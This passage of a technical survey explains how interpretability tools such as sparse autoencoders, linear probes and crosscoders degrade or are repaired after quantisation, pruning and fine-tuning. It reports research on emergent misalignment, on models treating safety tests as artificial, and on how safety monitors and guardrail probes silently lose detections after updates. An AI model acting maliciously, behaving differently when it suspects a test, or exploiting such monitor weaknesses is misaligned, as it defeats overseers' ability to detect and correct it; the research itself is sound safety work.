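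Most of that damage is partial. Even at 6 bits, no active latent's correlation fell below 0.5. Latents with the weakest peak activations were the most fragile. In the lowest quarter by peak activation, 5 per cent survived, compared with 92 per cent in the highest quarter. A user could therefore predict fairly well, before compressing a model, which latents to distrust. The share that survives also depends on the correlation cut-off. On the much smaller Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80 per cent of latents survived at a cut-off of 0.8, 62 per cent at 0.9 and 44 per cent at 0.95.

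Pruning, the other common form of compression, sets some weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran Google's SAEs on pruned Gemma models. For Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained in the full model, 2.4 per cent after Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7 per cent after magnitude pruning removed half. They conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable up to moderate levels of Wanda pruning.

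The paper's perplexity figures suggest that conclusion is too generous. Removing half the weights with Wanda raised Gemma 3 1B's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the model could barely predict text, yet the SAE still reconstructed 97.6 per cent of the variance. Explained variance this high therefore doesn't show that the model still computes anything useful. A milder case supports the conclusion better. Removing 30 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's weights raised its perplexity from 410 to 489 and the share of variance its SAE missed from 26.7 to 28.3 per cent.

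None of these results compares the old SAE with one trained on the changed model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made that comparison on Gemma 2 2B after pruning half its weights with Wanda. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7 per cent of the variance and the new one 88.3 per cent. Splicing in the original SAE raised the loss by 0.11, while splicing in the new one raised it by 0.17, so the two measures give opposite rankings, as they did for Qwen. The gap in explained variance was larger elsewhere in the layer. The old SAE explained 80.2 per cent of the variance in the attention block's output, against 85.9 per cent for the new one, and 63.1 against 75.0 per cent in the feed-forward block's output.

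Borobia and colleagues report that Google's SAE explained about 63 per cent of the variance, compared with 87 per cent in the other study, for the same model, layer, pruning method and share of weights removed. The two teams differed in details such as the text they used to choose which weights to remove, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between the two.

### How AI companies use it

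At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied a base dictionary to far larger models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the residual stream in the base version of GPT-4o. They used about 136 billion tokens of text from the pretraining distribution, and the SAE kept the 64 strongest latents for each token. They then ran it unchanged on the finished chat model and on many copies they had fine-tuned to give good or bad advice.

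Researchers looked for the source of "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrowly bad answers makes a model malicious in general. They ran the same prompts through the original chat model and the fine-tuned one, averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They took the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most and steered the original model with each one's decoder direction. They then kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment at strengths that left the model's answers coherent. A latent for a "toxic persona" controlled the misalignment most strongly.

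The design assumes that the concepts that matter already exist after pretraining, a hypothesis Wang and colleagues state explicitly. It also assumes that each latent still reads and writes the same concept after chat training and fine-tuning on advice. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the dictionary lacks, it ends up in the reconstruction error or spreads over unrelated latents, and ranking the latents will not reveal it.

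Two features of the method reduce the risk. First, both models in each comparison have had chat training, so any error the base SAE makes equally on both cancels in the subtraction. Second, the decoder directions were tested by steering the models themselves. The ten latents could produce misalignment in the original chat model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones, which would be unlikely if their directions were unrelated to the behaviour. This is good evidence for those ten latents, but it doesn't show that the method found every relevant one.

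Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot taken partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, but it gives no figures. It then used the SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

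The latents' activations barely changed between snapshots on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on random chat prompts, but mostly in latents that track the format of a conversation. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several latents for fake or fictional content were among those that rose most. Anthropic later steered the final model away from these latents to see how it would act if it were less inclined to treat the tests as artificial. Results from tests that use only the Pile call for caution, because these snapshots differed least on that sort of text.

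### Separate dictionaries in the open suites

Most researchers depend on the dictionaries that companies release. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers the chat versions of Gemma 3 as well as the base models. Every base SAE in the suite has a chat counterpart, which McDougall and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base SAE on real users' prompts and the Gemma chat models' answers. Kissane and colleagues tried the same repair on Mistral, but they fine-tuned on the Pile instead of conversations.

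Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, but none has SAEs for both its base and chat versions. Six have SAEs trained on the base version, and Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on the chat version. Anyone studying the chat version of Qwen3-8B with this suite has to run the base SAE unchanged or fine-tune it.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of the gap with SAEs trained directly on Qwen3 chat models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use. The training text is FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so it contains few conversations. The SAEs were also trained separately from *Qwen-Scope*'s and on different text, so a researcher comparing a base model with its chat version must first match the two dictionaries.

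## How fast do frozen tools go out of date, and can they be repaired?

Moving from a base model to its chat version is a single update, but models in use may go through several, and a tool that still works after the first can fail after the third. A frozen tool is stale when it does worse on the updated model than an adapted copy of the same tool. Gupte and colleagues followed SAEs through five rounds of training and express this definition as a formula for dictionaries.

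### The cost of keeping an old dictionary

The formula uses a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE that keeps k directions of the activation space and discards the rest. The directions have length 1, lie at right angles to each other, and form the columns of a matrix W. If h is an activation with the mean subtracted, its reconstruction is Ph, where P = WWᵀ. The average squared error is

L(P; Σ) = E‖h − Ph‖² = tr[(I − P)Σ]

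where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is the total variance in the discarded directions, so the best choice of P keeps the k directions with the most variance.

Let P₀ be the best choice for the original model, and Pₜ the best choice for the model after t updates, whose activations have covariance Σₜ. Staleness is the old dictionary's error on the updated model minus the adapted dictionary's error on the same model:

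S(t) = L(P₀; Σₜ) − L(Pₜ; Σₜ)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and the dictionary keeps only the first direction, so its error is 1. An update then rotates the activations by 30 degrees, leaving the variances along the rotated axes at 4 and 1. The old direction now captures 4 × cos²30° + 1 × sin²30° = 3.25 of the total variance of 5, so its error is 1.75. An adapted dictionary rotates with the activations and still has an error of 1. Staleness is the difference between these errors, 0.75, and the old dictionary's explained variance has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent.

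In this example, staleness equals the difference between the two variances times the squared sine of the angle, or 3 × 0.25. With more directions, there are only bounds:

γ‖sin Θ‖² ≤ S(t) ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)‖sin Θ‖²

Θ contains the angles between the old and new sets of kept directions. The lower bound uses γ, the gap in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded, and the upper bound uses the gap between the largest and smallest variances. Small rotations add very little error. In the example, a rotation of 10 degrees adds 0.09 and one of 20 degrees adds 0.35, so if each update rotates the activations a bit further in the same direction, a dictionary can look safe at first and then decline faster.

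A larger error doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is stale. If the update had raised both variances by 1 and rotated nothing, the old dictionary's error would have doubled from 1 to 2, but no other single direction would have done better. Only a comparison with an adapted dictionary can distinguish this case from staleness. In a real SAE, larger activations can also push more latents over their thresholds, so the set of active latents may change even without a rotation.

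### Five generations of training on model output

Gupte and colleagues measured staleness in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each generation, they sampled about 5.1 million tokens from the current model and trained it on that text alone to produce the next. Because any further training moves the activations, they also trained a control for each model from the same checkpoint and for the same number of steps, but on a fresh slice of the Pile in each generation. They define damage as how much worse an SAE does on the model trained on its own output than on the control from the same generation.

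The models themselves got worse. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times the control's.

Gupte and colleagues ran the original SAEs unchanged on Pythia at layer 8 of 12, using three SAE designs and dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Reconstruction and sparsity got worse each generation in every configuration, and the largest dictionary suffered most. On Gemma, the damage depended strongly on depth. The SAE at layer 5 stayed largely stable, the one at layer 12 developed a moderate gap from the control, and the one at layer 19 fell further behind the control each generation. Gupte and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that early layers track properties of individual tokens, which synthetic and human text share, while later layers represent meanings that narrow as a model trains on its own output.

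They then fine-tuned the original SAEs on each generation, separately for the two kinds of training. This removed most of the reconstruction gap in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma, even at layer 19. In the linear model, the interpretation is exact:

frozen gap − adapted gap = S(own output) − S(real text)

Adaptation removed nearly all of the gap, so most of the gap was extra staleness caused by training on model output. Any gap left after adaptation would mean that the new activations are harder to reconstruct with any dictionary.

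The individual latents recovered less well. In Pythia, the information stayed spread over more latents than in the control. Probes on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a language or the topic of a news story, showed this, and the loss was greatest for probes limited to a single latent. Another test trains a classifier on data in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, then deletes the latents most associated with gender to see whether the classifier predicts profession better. This test also showed damage, which fine-tuning did not reliably repair. A third test, which deletes the latents for one class and checks that other classes are unaffected, showed almost no damage.

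A change of basis explains how reconstruction can recover without the latents. Suppose Q is a rotation among the k kept directions, and the adapted dictionary is W′ = WQ instead of W. Then

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so both dictionaries give the same reconstruction of every activation. But the latent strengths change from z to z′ = Qᵀz. Take two latents, where z₁ is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and z₂ is 1 or −1 for some unrelated reason. A 45-degree rotation gives

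z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

When z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs, z′₁ is 0 and gives no information about the concept. If all four sign combinations are equally common, a probe on z′₁ alone is at chance in half the cases, so its accuracy is at best 75 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a probe on z₁ alone. A probe on both new latents recovers the concept perfectly by subtracting the second from the first.

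An SAE is less free to rotate than this, because its sparsity penalty discourages spreading information over many latents. So although fine-tuning can restore reconstruction without restoring the latents, it may restore both. In Gemma, fine-tuning largely repaired the probes on a few latents as well.

The study has only one training run per model and type of text, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the pattern. Gemma also trained in a number format that can round very small weight updates to zero. It may have changed less than Pythia for that reason, which makes the two hard to compare. Training only on a model's own output is also an extreme case that few developers would choose.

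### Frozen probes after routine updates

Quantisation and light fine-tuning are much more common. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and ran them on updated copies of the same models. The probes covered four concepts: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, whether or not the model refuses them. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data.

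The 12 updates were five kinds of quantisation and seven fine-tuned versions. Of the fine-tuned versions, three used LoRA adapters trained for general instructions, safety or privacy, three had the same adapters merged into the weights, and one used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Two models, four concepts, 12 updates, six layers and five versions make 2,880 combinations. Duan completed 2,520, because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantisation methods.

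The metric is AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Duan counts a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
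| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and nearly the same probes failed either way. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how the model is served. QLoRA had the highest rate of large drops, but some of the difference may come from the training data, because its only adapter was trained for safety, while the LoRA rows also include general and privacy training.

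The low rates for quantisation are compatible with Duan's earlier finding that rounding to 4 bits damaged most of Gemma's SAE latents, because the probe benchmark used gentler methods, designed to limit the damage, and a less strict test. Duan's test required a latent to keep almost the same activations as before. A probe only has to keep positive examples above negative ones, and it can average out errors over thousands of coordinates, so a model can pass the probe test and fail the latent test.

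How often a probe failed depended as much on its concept as on the update:

| Concept | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates pool all 12 updates, including quantisation. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow concept that may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Privacy training also directly changed how the models handle such text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because safety training left the refusal-compliance probe comparatively stable. The high-stakes rate is weaker evidence about real conversations because the examples are synthetic templates.

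The benchmark is less precise than its number of cases suggests. Merged adapters have the same weights as unmerged ones, so the 1,680 fine-tuning results come from eight trained adapters, four for each model. The contrast with quantisation is too large for this to matter, but the exact rates could easily change with other models or training data.

### Large rotations that do little harm

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but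 the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used to develop them and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

If rotation had been the only change, the probe would have kept a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle. For the reasoning models, that share would have been 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely vary. As in the two-coordinate example, the damage from a rotation depends on the variance in the directions involved as well as on the angle, so the angle is a poor test of whether a probe is stale.

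This result fits the benchmark better than it first appears to, because Tsatsos developed the probes on XSTest, whose prompts were also used for the benchmark's refusal-compliance probe, the most stable of the four. Refusal stayed readable after much heavier training than the small adapter that was often enough to spoil a probe for personal information.

### How quickly directions move

How fast a frozen tool goes out of date depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe direction across the training stages of the open OLMo models. The cosine between the direction in the 7-billion-parameter base model and in its post-trained versions was 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. The cosine between the first post-training stage, supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. The 32-billion-parameter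 model showed the same pattern, with a cosine of 0.83 between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. A probe built after supervised fine-tuning would have needed far less updating than one built on the base model.

Later training stages can cause larger changes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation before and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the two versions averaged only 0.45 across layers. The activations as a whole changed very little in the first layer (a cosine of 0.99 with the originals) and most in layer 28 (0.49), which is consistent with the late-layer staleness in Gemma. But the separating direction changed most around layer 15 and less in later layers, so the layer where a dictionary lasts longest may not be the one where a particular probe does.

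If training continues without a break, a frozen probe can fail completely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

Checking every probe after every update takes labelled data, so Duan also tried to predict the failures in advance. The predictor used facts available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and how far apart the two classes lay. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing which probes to recheck. It also worked on types of update it had not been trained on, but on an unseen model it was hardly better than a lookup table.

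### Repairing a probe without labels

A stale probe can be repaired if the updated model still encodes the concept, even if it does so differently. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated model's activations. Across 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost, so the updated model usually still encoded the concept.

Training a new probe takes labels. The label-free repair, which Duan calls realignment, instead turns the updated model's activations back into something the old probe can read:

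1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both models. At the probe's layer, record the activation h from the old model and h′ from the updated one.
2. Find the matrix A that brings each Ah′ as close as possible to its partner h. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over the prompts.
3. From then on, run only the updated model, multiply each activation by A, and apply the old probe to the result.

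We can illustrate this with the four true and false statements from the first worked example, using the truth probe θ = (2, −1) with a threshold of 2.5. Suppose fine-tuning adds the first coordinate to the second, so that (h₁, h₂) becomes (h₁, h₁ + h₂).

| Statement | Old activation | Updated activation | Frozen probe | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 1) | (4, 5) | 3 | 7 |
| True | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 1 | 3 |
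| False | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | −2 | −1 |
| False | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The frozen probe now scores the second true statement below the threshold. Least squares on the four pairs finds the map that subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which restores the original activations and all four original scores. The fit does not use the labels, and the same map repairs every linear probe at that layer. The map can also be built into the probe, because θ · (Ah′) equals (Aᵀθ) · h′. In this example Aᵀθ = (3, −1), and applying it to the updated activation (2, 3) gives 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, as in the table.

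Duan tried this on 216 cases. In 105 of them, the frozen probe was still good enough, and realignment repaired the other 111.

| Concept | Cases repaired, out of 54 | AUC before the update | AUC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmful requests | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes situations | 24 | not given | not given |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | not given | not given |

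A case counted as repaired if the probe regained half the AUC it had lost or rose above 0.70. That is a fairly low bar, so the recovered scores are better evidence than the fact that every case passed. The personal information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and regained essentially all of it. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on fitting the map to correctly paired activations.

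*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar result for the probes that had fallen to near chance. A linear map with an added offset restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and recovering the rest required stretching or mixing along roughly 16 to 64 further directions.

Refitting a probe sometimes recovers only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe for information in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, recovering about half the loss. The model may have dropped some of the information, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

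Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. After an update, the anchors go through the new model too. If the update rotates all activations together, the angles stay the same and the probe needs no repair. These probes held up better after updates than ordinary ones but scored slightly lower on the original model, with an AUC of 0.949 compared with 0.965 on one set of safety prompts.

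### A good ranking with a bad threshold

In the table of four statements, the frozen probe still scores both true statements above both false ones, so its AUC is 1, but at the old threshold it misses one of the true ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this combination of good ranking and a failed threshold is common in practice. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and froze both. They then replaced the model with a public successor in 18 tests covering 16 updates.

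The share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The worst case was the move from the base to the chat version of Mistral-7B, where this share rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent while AUC fell by only 0.0058. None of the 18 probes was stale by the Duan benchmark's criteria.

A drop in detections is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms because it is harder to notice. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, although its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

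Very little training is enough to cause the problem. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several datasets. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, false alarms at the worst layer were 21 times the target. After 100 steps they were about 10 times the target, so more training does not always do more damage. After 25 steps on general instruction data, they were only 1.6 times the target.

The false-alarm rate usually changes because an update shifts the scores of harmless prompts up or down and widens or narrows their spread. A statistical model using only these two changes predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 cases. The shift alone gave this accuracy in 73 per cent of cases.

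Realignment often fails to fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, since Duan does not specify the fitting method. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map (ridge regression) and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. Even a small error in the map can matter, because the threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

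The remedy is to run a stored set of 1,000 harmless prompts through the updated model and choose the threshold again. In the nine tests Shire and Kim report, this returned the false-alarm rate to within 2 per cent of its target. It needs no new labels, but it can't restore lost detection. For the Mistral update with the 15 per cent false-alarm rate, the new threshold caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update.

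### Freezing directions on purpose

Researchers also freeze tools deliberately, to measure how a model changes. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used fixed directions to detect when narrow training makes a model broadly malicious. They studied four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

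For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and combined each with 30 questions. The trait direction is the difference between the two average activations, as in the truth example, scaled to length 1. They computed the directions once, on the model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

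Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

Here dₜ is the direction for trait t, h̄₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning, and h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. Each model has its own random forest, a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers. Each forest was trained on fine-tuning runs on four datasets, with the answers graded by GPT-4o. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6 per cent.

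On three other datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. The choice of traits matters, since seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and seven style directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent. An SAE with 256 latents, trained on each original model, missed at least 31.8 per cent.

The monitor can work as long as movement along the seven directions keeps a stable relation to the behaviour GPT-4o graded, even if the honesty direction no longer represents honesty. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as seven separate measurements of character. The rankings of the traits by usefulness were almost unrelated across models.

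A further test shows that the monitor distinguishes harmful training from harmless training. The team fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was 21 per cent as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

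The alarm gives little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it came before the misaligned behaviour crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its advantage is that it can reduce testing by showing which checkpoints deserve a full behavioural test.

The learned relation goes out of date even though the directions are fixed. After full fine-tuning instead of adapter training, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of at least 0.92, but at the old threshold it missed about 21.5 per cent of the dangerous ones. Full fine-tuning produced most of the drift within ten steps, while LoRA took about 60. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on the larger model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. The monitor failed if the model was misaligned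 before training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

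## How does a crosscoder learn one dictionary for several models?

Fine-tuning an old SAE on a new model gives a second dictionary, which may have drifted from the first. A crosscoder avoids this because it is a single new dictionary trained on both models at once. Each latent has one activation strength, shared by both models, and a separate decoder direction for each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They first used it to follow features through the layers of one model, and then to compare a base model with its chat version.

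### From paired activations to one set of latents

Training starts by running the same text through both models. Each token then has a pair of activations, x₁ from the base model and x₂ from the chat model. The encoder has a separate matrix for each model, adds the two results, and produces one list of strengths:

f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

Two decoders rebuild the two activations from the same list:

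x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

Here d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are latent i's decoder directions in the two models, and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. This L1 form of the penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the lengths of its directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the dictionary sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

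If only the chat model has a concept, a long decoder direction for it in the base model would make the base reconstruction worse and raise the penalty. Training therefore shrinks that direction towards zero, and the lengths of a latent's two directions show which model it belongs to. The usual score is the chat model's share of the total length:

R = ‖d₂ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

Suppose again that activations have two coordinates, and a crosscoder has three latents.

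| Latent | Base direction | Chat direction | Lengths | R | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.03, 0.04) | 1 and 0.05 | 0.05 | Base-only |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 3 | (0.04, −0.03) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.05 and 1 | 0.95 | Chat-only |

On a token where the strengths are 0, 1 and 2 and the offsets are zero, the base reconstruction is (2, −1) + 2 × (0.04, −0.03) = (2.08, −1.06). The chat reconstruction is (1, 2) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.6, 3.2). Deleting latent 3 would move the base reconstruction by 0.1 and the chat reconstruction by 2. No natural cut-off separates the groups, but values such as 0.2 and 0.8 are sensible when most latents lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

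Latent 2 counts as shared although its two directions are at right angles. They are the truth directions of the relabelled models A and B, where copying the vector failed. A crosscoder treats two directions as one latent if they are useful on the same tokens, wherever they point, so the two models don't need to use the same coordinates. R also ignores the encoder, which can mislead. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders trained across layers, found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers while only one or two layers effectively drove each latent's activation. Similarly, a latent shared by two models could have equal decoder lengths while its activation came almost entirely from one model.

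The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions, one for each model. Lindsey and colleagues chose this over the more obvious option of treating the two directions as one long vector. If a latent had length 1 in both models, the long vector would have length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents would have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty would favour shared latents. With the sum, one shared latent and two separate ones receive the same penalty.

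Many later crosscoders use BatchTopK instead of a penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest latent strengths and sets the rest to zero, so tokens use k latents on average but a complicated token can use more. The loss then consists of the reconstruction errors and a term that revives latents that never activate. BatchTopK restores some pressure to share latents between models, because a shared latent takes up only one of the n × k places where two separate latents would take up two.

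### The first comparison of a base and a chat model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values of R fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and the rest shared. Some of the base-only latents represented the kinds of human-assistant conversations that Claude's training discourages.

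The two decoder directions were closely aligned for almost all the shared latents, which agrees with evidence from other models that fine-tuning mostly leaves coordinates unchanged. But for a few thousand, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. An SAE copied from the base model would read and write these concepts along the wrong direction, and its output would not show which latents were affected.

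They acknowledged that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the model-specific latents made no immediate sense. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to activate often and on several unrelated things. Sorting by length can also put a latent in the wrong group.

Choosing the training text is difficult because base and chat models are suited to different input formats. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which repeated the method on Gemma 2, labelled the two speakers in plain text instead of using Gemma's official chat format, because the official format often broke the base model. Using the official format for the chat model alone would have given the two models different tokens. However, some chat-specific latents may activate mainly on the official format's special tokens, and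 a crosscoder trained without those tokens can't learn those latents.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

The formulas extend to any number of versions, each with its own encoder matrix and decoder. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from the random initial weights to the final step, 143,000. They used 800 million tokens and up to 98,304 latents. The length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint then shows how the concept developed during training.

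They tested this interpretation of the decoder lengths by training probes at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether a latent was active. Probe error and decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so a checkpoint where a latent's decoder direction is long usually contains the information needed to predict whether that latent is active.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random initial weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and mostly lasted. Simpler latents tended to appear earlier. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. There were many exceptions, since a language model's complexity ratings for 100 latents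 had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time of peak strength.

The directions also changed abruptly around step 1,000 (0.7 per cent of the way through training). A typical latent's direction after this point was nearly at right angles to its direction before. The directions then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled what they had been soon after the change. A steering vector built before step 1,000 would therefore be almost useless on a later checkpoint, while one built soon after might keep some of its effect to the end of training.

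A long decoder direction shows that a concept is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared the effects of latents on behaviour. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints at a time, from three models with about a billion parameters each. Their task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. A latent's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is how far the model's preference moves towards the wrong word when the latent's strength is set to zero. They estimated this from gradients and turned it into a share for each checkpoint:

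RelIE₁ = |IE₁| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

The table gives these shares for four latents in Pythia-1B after it had trained on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the latent detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
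| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

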